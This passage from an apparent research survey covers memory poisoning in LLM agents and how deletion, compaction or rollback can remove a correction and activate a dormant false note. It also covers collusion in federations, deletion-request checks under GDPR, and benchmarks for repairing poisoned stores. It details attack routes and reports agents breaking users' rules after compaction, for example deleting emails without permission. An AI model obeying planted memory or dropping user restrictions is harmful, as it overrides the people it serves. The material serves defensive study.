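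Corrections don't always stop an attack, however. Zang and colleagues' attack usually succeeded even though the memory also held the correct answers. If an agent was already ignoring a correction, deleting it would change little.

More direct evidence comes from agents that lose a rule they had been following. Long-running agents periodically compact a session, replacing the earlier part with a summary that may omit a rule. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents a rule early in a session and later asked them to do something it prohibited. None of the seven models broke the rule when the whole session was in view, but after compaction they broke it 30% of the time. In a more controlled test, one model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary.

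When the rule came from a memory entry, compaction raised the violation rate by 45 points. The effect was much larger for an organisation's own rules than for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway. In one test, the rule was a spending limit, which is similar to the refund rule, and violations rose by 43 points.

Other researchers found the same pattern. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any without permission. The agent obeyed in all 100 sessions before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models in four domains and found that the missing restrictions caused the harm, not the shorter context, since it recorded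 no loss of control when the summary preserved the user's restrictions but a substantial rate when the summary omitted them.

Summaries may be especially likely to drop corrections. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, summaries kept about 81% of users' constraints, but dropped instructions on how to work and what not to do about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover a description of the product from the files it has written, but a warning may exist only in its context.

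These experiments don't include a poisoned record. When a rule disappears, the agent reverts to its defaults. In Chen's tests, agents that had never seen the rule took the prohibited action 47% of the time. A false note saying the action is allowed would presumably raise this rate, but nobody has measured by how much.

Deleting a correction would work differently in some memory systems, such as Graphiti, which marks a fact as invalid when a later statement contradicts it. Suppose an employee's correction has caused the system to mark the poisoned refund note as invalid, and the employee then asks the shop to delete the correction. Exact unlearning would require removing the mark too, because the system would never have made it without the correction, and the poisoned note would become valid again. Keeping the mark would be safer but would retain a trace of the deleted record. It would also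 help only if retrieval took the mark into account, which Shen and colleagues found it doesn't always do.

### A rollback discards later corrections (inferred)

A rollback returns an agent to an earlier saved state. Suppose an attacker plants the refund note on Monday, the shop saves a checkpoint on Tuesday, and an employee adds a correction on Wednesday. On Thursday, the shop restores Tuesday's checkpoint to fix an unrelated problem. The restored memory contains the poisoned note but not the correction.

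*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tests restoring a backup made before a legitimate update. Every successful restore removed the update, which, according to the paper, follows from the test's design. Measurements of ordinary work give a better idea of what a shop might lose. The median session changed one part of the agent's saved state, and averages for different kinds of use ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 parts.

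A defence can trigger a rollback automatically. In one case from *SafeHarness* (2026), an attacker inserted four invented conversation turns in which the user authorised destructive commands. The defence intercepted four tool calls, flagged the conversation as tampered with and rolled the agent back. If such a rollback covers long-term memory, an attacker might be able to remove a recent correction by launching a second attack obvious enough for the defence to catch.

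The survey *Always-On Agents* warns that recovery can restore a permission that an agent had already used up or lost, and the agent may then repeat a payment, for example. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers provide any rollback mechanism. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) identifies five ways in which restoring a checkpoint can break an agent's security, but notes that whether anyone can exploit them depends on the application and the attacker's abilities. Nobody appears to have checked whether an old poisoned memory starts to affect an agent after a restore.

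### The agent fills the gap from a bad source (partly supported)

An agent that has lost a record may look for the information again. If the shop deletes its refund rule, the agent might search a shared folder, find a document where an attacker has written that late refunds need no approval, and store that as the rule. In this case, the poison doesn't have to be in memory when the deletion happens.

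*EvolvAttack* tested one kind of refilling by removing every attack entry from the agent's memory in round 13. Later interactions that contained the trigger added new attack entries, and the attack again reached a 100% success rate. But the new entries came from the agent's own backdoored model, and the deleted entries were the poison itself.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), a developer makes a model forget something. A customer then builds an agent around the model and uses tools of their choice to recover what it forgot. Because the customer controls the tools, they could presumably supply a false answer as easily as the true one. Neither paper examines a case where a harmless record is deleted and an attacker provides the replacement.

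### Unlearning lifts suppression in shared weights (demonstrated only in image classifiers)

This is the only route with a complete demonstration, which comes from the camouflage experiments, including the federated ones by Lu and colleagues. For agents, it is still an inference because nobody has tested it on the language models they use.

If a federation fine-tunes its model on agents' logs, this route could combine with the loss of a correction, because the same correction might be in both an agent's memory and the logs. An unlearning method should clean both, but one deletion request would then remove the suppressor from both places.

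### How far does the comparison with camouflage hold?

A correcting record, like a set of camouflage samples, suppresses something harmful until somebody deletes the record. Ms Ortiz's case also resembles the clean unlearning attack by Arazzi and colleagues, in which the attacker requests the deletion of unaltered pictures. Her conversation was ordinary too, and deleting it still allowed the poisoned memory to take effect.

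But a memory store is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. The shop can copy its store, delete the conversation from the copy, ask about a late refund and see which three records come back. To preview the deletion of training data, a company would have to do the unlearning and then test the new model with the right trigger, which it doesn't know. A mistake is also easier to reverse in memory. Putting a displaced record back pushes the poison out of the results immediately, whereas correcting a model's weights takes more training.

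The preview covers only the questions the shop tests, because retrieval varies with the question. If the test question is how long refunds usually take, the poisoned note might rank tenth both before and after the deletion, and the shop would learn nothing about late refunds. The ranking also changes as the agent stores and deletes records, so a deletion that is harmless today might lead the agent to retrieve the poisoned note next week, after other records have gone. A camouflaged backdoor in a trained model is harder to find, but it stays the same until the company next updates the model.

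In the image experiments, attackers requested the deletion of hundreds of samples, but in an agent's memory, deleting one record can be enough. Whether a correction works also depends on how the agent weighs it against the false note, so the same agent may follow the correction in one session and the false note in the next.

Perhaps the most important difference is the attacker's motive. An attacker who uses camouflage has to plant everything before training ends, and the delay helps the backdoor get past the company's checks. An agent's memory stays open to changes, so someone who can still write to it could just add a more effective false note without waiting for a deletion. Planned activation makes sense mainly when the operator reviews new records but not deletions, when the attacker can no longer write to the memory, or when the attacker wants the harm to look like a side effect of somebody's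 privacy request. Deliberate attacks of this kind may therefore be rarer than the comparison suggests. This argument doesn't apply to accidental activation, which needs no motive.

### Harmless pieces that combine across agents

An operator who examined each record or agent separately could miss harm that depends on several of them. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence in *Collaborative Shadows*. They split a harmful program into pieces that do nothing by themselves and hid them in tools that a team of agents uses. When a specially written request leads the agents to use the right tools, the pieces end up in the agents' memories, and the attacker then collects them and runs the whole program.

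The program's task was to steal data that the researchers had invented. With five different models, it succeeded 95% to 100% of the time on two benchmarks, and the agents did their normal work about as well as before. On a set of harder tasks, where the agents often failed at the work itself, the success rate was between 51% and 77%. When the tools contained the pieces but the request was ordinary, the success rate was close to zero, so an ordinary test of the team would almost certainly miss the attack.

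For deletion, though, the attack is only indirect evidence. The agents don't combine the pieces by reasoning about them, because the attacker's own software does that. The attacker also has to alter the tools, send the request and read the agents' memories afterwards. And the logic runs the other way. Zhu and colleagues' attack needs every piece $p_1, \dots, p_k$ to be present, while activation by deletion needs the poison $p$ to be present and the suppressor $s$ to be absent:

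$$\text{harm} = p_1 \land p_2 \land \dots \land p_k \qquad\text{compared with}\qquad \text{harm} = p \land \lnot s$$

Deleting a piece would disable the first attack, but deleting the suppressor would enable the second. In both attacks, nobody can judge a record without knowing what else is in the system.

*MemIncept* describes an attack on a single agent's memory that uses a set of harmless-looking queries. The queries influence the agent together, because records that look harmless usually have little effect one at a time.

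In a federation, one member could contribute the poisoned memory and another the memory that suppresses it. Suppose the shop belongs to a group of retailers whose agents share a library of notes. One retailer contributed the false refund note and another contributed a correction. The second retailer leaves the group and asks the coordinator to delete its notes. The coordinator checks them, finds nothing wrong and deletes them. Every agent that reads the library loses the correction at once.

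The dependency graph that Wang and colleagues use for agentic unlearning might not reveal the problem. They acknowledge that it may miss information that flows between agents. Within one agent, it links two entries only if the system made one from the other. The correction contradicts the false note, but neither was made from the other, so the graph wouldn't link them.

### Who could make it happen?

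To activate a poisoned memory on purpose, an attacker needs a poisoned entry in the store, something that suppresses it, and a way to remove the suppressor. Seeing how the agent behaves also helps, but many attackers can't. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), the attacker tries to get the agent to skip a safety step by making it believe the step is already complete. This attacker can write to the agent's memory but can't watch the agent run or read what the agent has already written there. An attacker with so little information wouldn't know how high its note ranked in retrieval, so it couldn't tell which deletion would help.

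Some outsiders might be able to remove a suppressor without permission to delete it. Chen tested an attacker who controls only material that the agent reads and uses that material to get a rule left out of the next summary. Averaged over the seven models, agents broke the rule 26% to 28% of the time, slightly less than after ordinary compaction. But the attack worked on some models whose summaries otherwise kept the rule. With GLM-5.1, one version raised the violation rate from 0% to 22%. An optimised version raised the rate from 0% to 65% on a model that had resisted the simpler attack.

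*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar threat to long-term memory. An attacker adds many near-copies of a safety record, and the memory system merges or discards the original during cleanup. The paper says direct attacks of this kind have received relatively little study.

The table compares five kinds of attacker. The abilities are typical ones, since they vary from system to system.

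| Attacker | Can write | Can delete | Can observe | Closest studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Messages to the agent, or documents it reads | Their own records on request, and perhaps a rule through compaction | The agent's replies, or nothing | Sunil and colleagues on writing, Chen on removal |
| Malicious participant | Its own training data, skills and shared notes | Its own contributions | The shared model or library | Lu and colleagues, with image classifiers |
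| Colluding participants | Contributions from several members | Any of those contributions, in separate requests | Everything that those members receive | FedMUA, with images and tabular records |
| Compromised agent | Whatever that agent may write | Whatever that agent may delete, possibly including backups | Whatever that agent reads | *EvolvAttack*, *Self-State Attacks* |
| Dishonest operator | Anything in its own system | Anything, or nothing while claiming otherwise | Everything in its own system | Shang and colleagues, *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* |

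None of these studies covers attacks in which deleting one agent memory activates a poisoned one. A malicious participant is best placed to carry out such an attack, because a member of a federation can contribute both the poison and the memory that suppresses it, is entitled to withdraw its own contributions, and may be able to read the shared library to check whether the withdrawal worked. BadFU works this way in trained models.

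Two colluding participants would be harder to catch. One could contribute the false note, and the other could contribute the correction and later withdraw it. Anyone who checked the second participant's record would find only accurate contributions. FedMUA involved several malicious clients, but no shared memory.

A compromised agent or a dishonest operator usually has simpler options than using a deletion to activate a poisoned memory. An operator who controls the store can put the false refund note at the top of the results without waiting for a deletion. A deletion would mainly give the operator an excuse, because it could say it was only complying with a customer's request. A compromised agent is more of a threat during recovery. In *Self-State Attacks*, when an agent destroyed its own backups, restoring from a backup worked only if the backups were in protected storage that the agent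 couldn't reach.

Whether an outside user could activate a poisoned memory by deleting another depends largely on whether users share a memory store. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their benchmark, so it doesn't cover cases where one customer's deletion changes what the agent retrieves for another. Sunil and colleagues do study a shared store, but their attacker never deletes anything. Li and colleagues study an attacker who sends only deletion requests, but those requests affect a model's weights rather than an agent's memory, and there is no planted poison to activate.

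The person who plants the poison also doesn't need any connection to the person who requests the deletion. Any of the attackers in the table could leave a false note that has no effect because it ranks too low or a correction overrides it. Months later, Ms Ortiz could activate the note by asking the shop to delete her conversation for reasons of her own. The attacker wouldn't control or know when this happened, and a check for suspicious requests would find nothing wrong with hers.

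## How can a deletion request be checked before it is carried out?

Before deleting anything, an operator can check who is asking, whether the data belong to that person, what else the deletion will affect and how the system will behave afterwards. Ms Ortiz's request passes the first two checks, because she is who she says she is and the conversation is hers. The request is dangerous only because somebody else left a false note in the store, and an operator would have to check how the system would behave after the deletion to discover that.

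### Who is asking, and for what?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the legal side of the first two checks. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase "personal data concerning him or her" if one of six grounds applies. One is that the person has withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. Article 12 lets the organisation ask for more information if it has reasonable doubts about the requester's identity. The shop could therefore ask Ms Ortiz to confirm an order number, but it would struggle to justify demanding a passport from every customer.

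The right to erasure under Article 17 belongs to individual people, so a retailer that leaves a consortium can't use it to withdraw its business notes and has to rely on its contract with the other members. The pictures in the camouflage experiments would probably fall outside the article too, since a doctored photo of a truck isn't usually personal data about whoever uploaded it. An operator may therefore have more freedom to question requests that resemble known attacks than to question requests like Ms Ortiz's.

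Identity checks stop impostors, but they don't stop attackers who ask to delete their own data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that for certain tasks, someone who controls a few data points can reconstruct almost the whole dataset just by requesting deletions. The attack works even when the system handles each request correctly, responding exactly as if it had been retrained without the deleted data.

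A simpler, invented example shows this kind of leak. A website publishes the median age of its users and updates it after every deletion. Five honest users are 31, 38, 44, 52 and 67 years old, and an attacker has registered four accounts with an age of 18. The published median is 31. The attacker deletes two of the accounts and the median becomes 38, then deletes the other two and it becomes 44. Each of these medians is the age of an honest user, and the attacker was entitled to delete all four accounts.

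Cohen and colleagues found that existing definitions of unlearning either allow such attacks or are too strict to permit even an exact sum. They propose a definition that protects the remaining data. Their attack targets privacy and uses no backdoor, but like activation by deletion, it works because owning a record gives someone power over more than that record.

### Who may change a shared memory?

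When many people use one memory store, the operator also needs rules about who may read, change and delete each record. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) says current multi-agent frameworks either share all memory or give each agent a separate store. It calls access control lists a "natural but unexplored solution", although researchers had already proposed something similar.

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, divide memory into private and shared records. Each record permanently lists when it was created, which user contributed it, which agents helped create it and which resources they used, such as a database. Two sets of permissions, which can change over time, determine which agents each user may use and which resources each agent may access. When agent $a$ serves user $u$ at time $t$, the records it could read are

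$$M(u,a,t) = \{\,m : A(m) \subseteq A(u,t) \;\text{and}\; R(m) \subseteq R(a,t)\,\}$$

Here $A(m)$ is the set of agents that helped create record $m$, and $R(m)$ is the set of resources they used. The user must have permission to use all of those agents, and the serving agent must have access to all of those resources. A further policy can then narrow the selection.

The permanent list makes it easy to look up who contributed a record. But the reading rule could let an agent see a false note without its correction. Suppose one of the shop's agents wrote the correction about late refunds after consulting the staff handbook, while the poisoned note came from an ordinary message. An agent without access to the handbook would see only the poisoned note. If the shop later withdrew another agent's access to the handbook, that agent would lose the correction too, and there would be no deletion request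 to check. This is an inference from the rule, not an experimental result.

Other designs restrict changes by role. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a system with owners, stewards and viewers. Viewers can add their own data but can't change the shared workspace, so they couldn't remove a correction from it, though an owner could.

In *AIM*, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label each memory private or public. Everyone can read public memories, and the search index hides private ones from all users except their owner. To test the system, the researchers wrote a benchmark of 672 messages from 93 invented users.

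With GPT-5.4, AIM applied the right label 96.0% of the time. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it chose exactly the right operations (create, read, update or delete a memory, or do nothing) for 58.8% of messages. This rose to 70.5% when the scoring allowed for earlier mistakes, for example by not expecting AIM to delete a memory it had never stored. These were the best results on each measure, and no single model achieved both. The figures don't show how often AIM handled deletions correctly. Labelling errors can expose a private fact to everyone or keep a correction from helping anyone but its author.

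The paper is also inconsistent about who can delete a public memory. The text allows only the user who created a memory to update or delete it, but the published algorithm deletes whichever memory visible to the user is most similar to their message. Under that algorithm, any customer could delete a public correction. The algorithm also sets no minimum similarity, so a request to forget something that was never stored could delete an unrelated memory. The limitations section says any user can edit public memories, which fits the algorithm better than the creator-only rule.

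Access rules also fail when the agent applies them badly. *GateMem* (2026) tests agents that share one memory among many people, such as the staff, patients and relatives at a clinic. The agent is told who is asking and which access rules apply. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 in two of the four settings. A violation means the agent revealed protected information or failed to refuse or redact.

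| Method | Correct answers to authorised questions, medical | Violations, medical | Correct answers to authorised questions, office | Violations, office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 91.4% | 10.4% | 89.6% | 33.9% |
| Plain retrieval | 64.8% | 25.0% | 74.0% | 29.8% |
| Retrieval that uses the access rules | 37.1% | 10.9% | 76.0% | 19.9% |
| Mem0 | 38.1% | 28.1% | 40.3% | 16.4% |

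Using the access rules during retrieval reduced violations in both settings, but in the medical one it also reduced the agent's correct answers by nearly half. These tests cover reading, and none of GateMem's three measures covers whether an agent refuses a deletion request from someone who has no right to make it.

### Why the data in the request can look harmless

An operator could also compare the forget set with the training data, which would expose some attacks, such as those that add text to the records in the request. In a federation, the server can't see the training data, but each client could send a cryptographic fingerprint of every record before training. The server could then confirm that a record in a later request hadn't changed. This is a suggestion, and it would show only that the client had declared the record in advance. The client could still have left it out of training.

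Camouflage samples would pass this test, and because their labels are correct, they may even look like better data than the poison that would remain after the deletion. Arazzi and colleagues expect filters for suspicious requests to be of limited use when the forget set contains only unaltered data, as it does in their clean unlearning attack.

The danger comes from how the deleted data relate to the remaining data, so it would probably be more useful to look for remaining records that closely resemble the deleted ones but disagree with them. In the image example, these would be pictures with the same checkerboard but a different label, and in the shop, a note that contradicts what Ms Ortiz's conversation says about refunds. This check is also untested, and a dataset that nobody has tampered with may contain many such disagreements.

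### Naming a target instead of supplying the data

A company can avoid using forget sets supplied by users. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, propose MAGE, a method in which the requester gives only the name of a person or other target, with a short description if the name is ambiguous. The company then works out what the model has learned about the target. A name is easier to review than a set of documents, and the requester doesn't have to hand over sensitive text again.

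MAGE builds its own forget set in several steps:

1. It asks the model about the target ten times and lists the people, places, dates and works in the answers.
2. It keeps items that appear in enough of the answers. With a threshold of 20%, an album that appears in four answers stays and a city that appears in one doesn't.
3. It asks how each of these items relates to the target, which reveals further items, and links them all in a graph.
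4. It follows paths through the graph, favouring strong links, and turns each link into a question whose answer is the target's name.
5. It writes similar questions about related people or things, which the model should still be able to answer.

An ordinary unlearning method then trains on these questions. The table shows results for negative preference optimisation on a Llama model with 7 billion weights, averaged over eight famous people. Each score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model still produced in the right order.

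| Source of the forget set | Knowledge of the target | Knowledge of related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Wikipedia and GPT-4 | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| Wikipedia and GPT-4o | 36.9% | 45.3% |
| Direct questions to the model | 68.4% | 67.9% |
| MAGE | 33.0% | 40.4% |

MAGE removed the most target knowledge with a training method that doesn't use the questions from the fifth step, but it damaged related knowledge almost as much. A method that does use them removed less target knowledge but also did less damage, leaving 48.6% of the target knowledge and 58.4% of the related knowledge.

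MAGE was weaker on the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. After training on MAGE's data, the model still produced 24.9% of the words in the deleted answers, compared with 3.4% when the same method used the benchmark's own forget set. The benchmark's set had an advantage because it contains the test questions. But most people who ask for deletion are probably more like these obscure authors than like celebrities, and a model's knowledge of them is harder to draw out. For one author, MAGE recovered the birthplace, the birth year and some of the books but missed the gender and the parents' jobs.

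Unlearning worked about as well when the statements in the forget set were all false as when they were all true, so it is unclear what the model forgets. Because the answer to each question is the target's name, the training may mostly teach the model to avoid that name.

MAGE would block the usual camouflage attack because it doesn't let the requester pick out individual training samples. But Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test it with hostile requests, and it can't check whether a requester may speak for the person named. The proxy unlearning attack, in which an attacker damages one concept by requesting the removal of harmless ones, needs only a list of names. An attacker might also build all of the camouflage around one invented name and then ask the company to forget that name, though nobody appears to have tried this. MAGE also works only on a model's weights, so the shop couldn't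 use it to find Ms Ortiz's conversation in an agent's memory.

### Monitoring requests and their effects

Yazdinejad and Fitz-Gerald (2026), in *Does ‘federated unlearning’ in AI improve data privacy*, argue that organisations should treat unlearning as a security-sensitive operation. They recommend checking where requests come from, tracking how the model's behaviour changes after a deletion, detecting repeated or suspicious requests, and designing methods that completely remove harmful influence. Their short article, written for general readers, reports no tests of these measures as defences.

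The article mainly discusses traces of planted patterns that an imperfect unlearning method leaves behind. It also describes hypothetical cases in which repeated deletion requests gradually degrade a model, or well-timed deletions bias a financial model.

The recommendations make sense against those threats. A limit on repeated requests would also slow the attack by Cohen and colleagues, unless the attacker spread the requests over several accounts. To detect gradual damage, the operator should compare the model with a fixed earlier version as well as with the previous one. If each of 20 deletions lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, no single step looks alarming, but the total loss is 6 points.

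These defences offer less protection against a deletion request that activates a hidden attack. BadFU needs only one request, from a genuine member of the federation, and barely affects ordinary accuracy, so tracking the model's behaviour would probably not reveal it. Removing everything harmful would stop the attack, but the request covers only the camouflage that hides it.

### Deleting everything a participant contributed

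A federation could refuse to delete selected samples and offer only to delete everything a participant has contributed. Against a lone attacker, this would remove the poison along with the camouflage, without the federation needing to know which samples were harmful. Nobody seems to have tested this rule as a defence, so we can only infer its strengths and weaknesses.

The rule fails if two participants collude, with one contributing the poison and the other the camouflage. If only the second participant leaves, the federation removes everything that participant supplied, and the poison remains with nothing to suppress it.

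Splitting the camouflage samples among more colluders could also hide the change. In the earlier counting example, 20 poison samples compete with 80 camouflage samples. If four participants held 20 camouflage samples each and left one after another, each departure would remove only a quarter of the camouflage.

| Camouflage holders who have left | Camouflage samples remaining | Estimated probability of the attacker's label |
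|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first two departures wouldn't change the toy model's result. In a real federation, camouflage in one client's data might suppress another client's poison less well, because each client trains separately between averages. In the BadFU experiments, one client held both the camouflage and the poison.

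The federation could remove linked participants together, but only if it knew they were linked. This rule would also work badly for ordinary requests. When one patient withdraws consent, the other hospitals can't reasonably discard everything her hospital contributed. An equivalent rule for a photo service would force users to give up a whole account to delete one picture. And if an honest retailer leaves its consortium, removing all its notes could delete a correction to another member's false note.

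### Trying the deletion on a copy

An operator could carry out the deletion on a copy of the system, test the copy and switch to it only if it passes. For a model that needs retraining, this adds little work, because the operator has to train the new model anyway and can keep the old one running in the meantime.

The trial can reveal a backdoor only if the tests include its trigger. Suppose the trigger is a three-by-three patch of pixels, each black or white, somewhere in a 32-by-32-pixel picture. The patch could have any of 512 patterns and 900 positions, which makes 460,800 combinations. Testing 1,000 of them at random would give about a 0.2% chance of hitting the right one. Similar patches might also set off the backdoor, which would improve the odds, but a trigger that used colours or a faint watermark would be much harder to find.

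The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also argues, for unlearning in general, that a method's security guarantee covers only the kinds of attacker it has been tested against, and that nobody can currently certify that a deployed method has removed knowledge rather than hidden it.

A backdoor detector might work better on the copy than on the original model, because the camouflage that hid the trigger is gone. The detectors are therefore worth rerunning, but a clean result doesn't prove that the copy has no backdoor, since Neural Cleanse missed even an ordinary one in the BadFU experiments.

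A federation must deploy the same copy of the model that passed the tests. Each client does its own training, so an attacker could keep using the camouflage during a trial and leave it out when the federation retrained the model for deployment.

A trial is more practical for an agent's memory, and it can cover far more than one question about refunds. The shop could replay last month's 2,000 customer questions on a copy of its memory store and compare the records retrieved for each question with and without Ms Ortiz's conversation. If the results change for 15 questions, an employee can read the records that moved up in the ranking. A note saying that late refunds no longer need approval is visibly wrong, even to an employee who doesn't know what the attack looks like.

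The replay would miss poison triggered by a phrase no customer has used yet. The shop could catch some of this poison by also searching the copy for records similar to the deleted conversation, since these are the most likely to take its place. However, MemPoison's triggers make an entry hard to retrieve without the right phrase, so this search could miss such entries too. Both steps are suggestions that still need to be tested.

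### When the law sets the deadline

These checks take time, and Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". Article 12 gives the organisation one month to tell the person what it has done. It can extend this by up to two months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must explain the delay within the first month. The memory trial would take a few hours at most, but retraining and testing a large shared model might need the extension.

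Suspicion alone is a weak reason to refuse. Article 12 allows an organisation to refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the organisation has to prove this. A request for somebody else's data or the hundredth request from one account might qualify, but an anomaly score probably wouldn't. Article 17 also has exceptions, including for legal claims and for data that the law requires an organisation to keep, which may cover a hospital's medical records. None of these exceptions is specifically about the safety of the AI system that holds the data. An organisation could probably justify a short check by its separate duty to keep personal data secure, but a court might not accept that justification for an open-ended investigation.

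Hiding the record from the agent before the check can activate an attack just as deleting it can. The agent retrieves only what it can see, so hiding Ms Ortiz's conversation also moves the poisoned note into third place. The shop should run the trial before changing the live store, or have an employee approve late refunds until the trial is finished.

If the trial exposes the false note, the shop has a reason to deal with it. Ms Ortiz still has a right to erasure, so the shop has to delete her conversation too.

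## How can poisoned memories be removed without causing new harm?

Once the shop has found the false note about refunds, it can delete the note, and the evidence suggests this usually works. It is harder to find every poisoned record and remove them all without losing harmless records the agent needs.

### When someone already knows which record is poisoned

The most favourable results come from Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison: Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats*. Their benchmark shares its name with the MemPoison attack but is separate work. Its 1,227 cases fall into three levels:

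- At level 1, a single record is openly false, like the note saying that late refunds no longer need approval.
- At level 2, several records each look plausible, and the harm appears only when the agent retrieves them together. One note might say that the shop has a new refund system, and another that requests in the new system skip the manager.
- At level 3, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises. A note might change the refund rule only during the January sale.

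In one test, the researchers removed the poison only from the records the agent had retrieved. In another, they deleted it from the store and ran the search again, so other records could take its place.

| Level | Corrupted answers with the poison retrieved | Corrupted answers after removing it from the retrieved records | Corrupted answers that became correct after deletion from the store |
|---|---|---|---|
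| 1, single record | 37.4% | 1.1% | 96.4% |
| 2, combined records | 86.2% | 1.8% | 90.5% |
| 3, dormant record | 53.9% | 3.0% | 93.1% |

Other records moved up after the deletion, as in the refund example, but here they did no noticeable harm. This was probably because each case contained one planted attack and the researchers removed all of it. If a second false note had ranked just below the first, deleting the first might have brought the second into the results.

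The researchers knew which records to delete, and they counted only cases where the agent had stored and retrieved the poison. The test therefore measures how well an agent recovers once somebody has found the poisoned records. Judging by the published figures, removing one record of a level 2 pair had about two thirds of the effect of removing both, so an operator who misses one may still prevent much of the harm.

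Filters were much worse at finding the poison. Gao and colleagues tested one that checks each new record for consistency before it is stored. The filter lowered the share of corrupted answers from 45% to 5% at level 1, but only from 52% to 23% at level 2 and from 77% to 28% at level 3. Such a filter can detect little in a record that is harmless by itself.

### When the agent has to find the poison itself

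*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a more realistic task. Its 310 cases cover office work, daily life, and code and science. In each case, the agent first stores something malicious during an ordinary task. The researchers then give the agent a copy of the poisoned memory and a general request to repair it. The request is the same in every case and doesn't identify the poison.

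A repair succeeds only if the malicious content is gone or neutralised and every harmless memory on a list is still there. Averaged over 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, the results were:

- In 56.1% of poisoned cases, the agent removed the poison and kept all the required memories.
- In 30.2%, it removed the poison but lost at least one required memory.
- In 6.4%, it kept the required memories but left the poison.
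- In the remaining 7.3%, it failed at both.

In MemSecBench, agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, but more than a third of those removals also deleted useful memories. If one of those memories corrected another false note, deleting it could activate that note. MemSecBench doesn't test for this because each case follows only one piece of malicious content.

The table shows how often repairs fully succeeded with two of the three language models. "Built-in files" means the memory that comes with the agent software.

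| Memory system | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in files | 87.5% | 46.3% | 51.2% | 37.1% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 35.1% | 62.0% | 31.8% |
| Mem0 with graph | 86.7% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.2% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 87.6% | 24.0% | 21.2% |

A-MEM gave the best results with OpenClaw and the worst with Hermes, so an operator needs to test a memory system in the agent that will use it before choosing it for repair. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers ran each case only once per combination, and the judging model's verdicts matched those of human annotators about 91% of the time.

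### Scoring a repair

Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for memory operations and tests how well an operator could use it to clean a poisoned store. The test uses the author's own benchmark, PurgeBench, which adds 30 hostile entries to a store. The entries belong to five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. It then applies one of seven cleaning procedures and calculates

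$$RC = \frac{2 \cdot ER \cdot UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

$ER$ is eradication, $UR$ is the usefulness that the store retains, and $RR$ is resistance to the poison's return. The fraction is the harmonic mean of the first two, which is low whenever either of them is low. These invented results show how the score behaves:

| Procedure | Eradication | Retained usefulness | Resistance to return | Score |
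|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wipe the store | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Careful purge | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Aggressive purge | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

An ordinary average of the first two columns would give 0.50 both for doing nothing and for wiping everything. The harmonic mean avoids that, but the aggressive purge still scores slightly higher, even though it removes half of the store's usefulness. The score also doesn't measure which harmless records survive, so losing the only correction to a false note might barely change it.

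In the actual test, the best procedure scored 0.64. It deleted every entry from an untrusted source and removed four of the five classes. If the classes were the same size, it would have eradicated 80% of the poison, and the harmonic mean would be 0.89 with no loss of usefulness. The procedure must then also have lost useful records, let some poison return, or both.

The only automatic methods that removed the fifth class, entangled entries, also destroyed the harmless content. An entangled entry is an otherwise legitimate record from a trusted source with a malicious instruction hidden in it. In the shop, one employee note might correctly give the warehouse's opening hours and also say that late refunds no longer need approval. Deleting the note would remove the false rule but also lose the hours. A person could write a new note containing only the hours, but someone would first have to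 notice the problem.

Detectors that examine content scored only 0.036. Munirathinam attributes this to the poison's use of plausible false statements, which the prompt-injection detectors in MPBench also often missed. Checking a record's source therefore helped far more than checking its content. That advantage depends on correct source labels, and in a federation a malicious member may count as a trusted source.

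These results come from 30 hostile entries in one type of store, on a benchmark by the same author. Other stores may handle deletion differently. In a separate compatibility test, deleting individual records through the connection to Cognee did nothing, because Cognee doesn't expose the identifiers needed. A repair tool could run there without removing the poison. The connections to Mem0, Letta and Cognee had the opposite problem with expiry rules, applying any rule without conditions to every record.

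The memorywire recovery tool reduces the risk of such mistakes by offering a preview and making its deletions reversible by default. It also sets aside suspicious records from trusted sources for a person to review.

### Weakening suspicious memories gradually

DREAM, the method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, keeps every memory and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1. It multiplies a memory's similarity to a question by that weight, so a memory with a low weight is less likely to reach the agent.

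DREAM repeats the following steps while the agent is offline:

1. It adds a little random noise to each memory's embedding.
2. It scores how stable the memory remains, using its similarity to the original embedding and to the average of the whole store.
3. It marks memories as suspicious if their scores are unusually far below the average.
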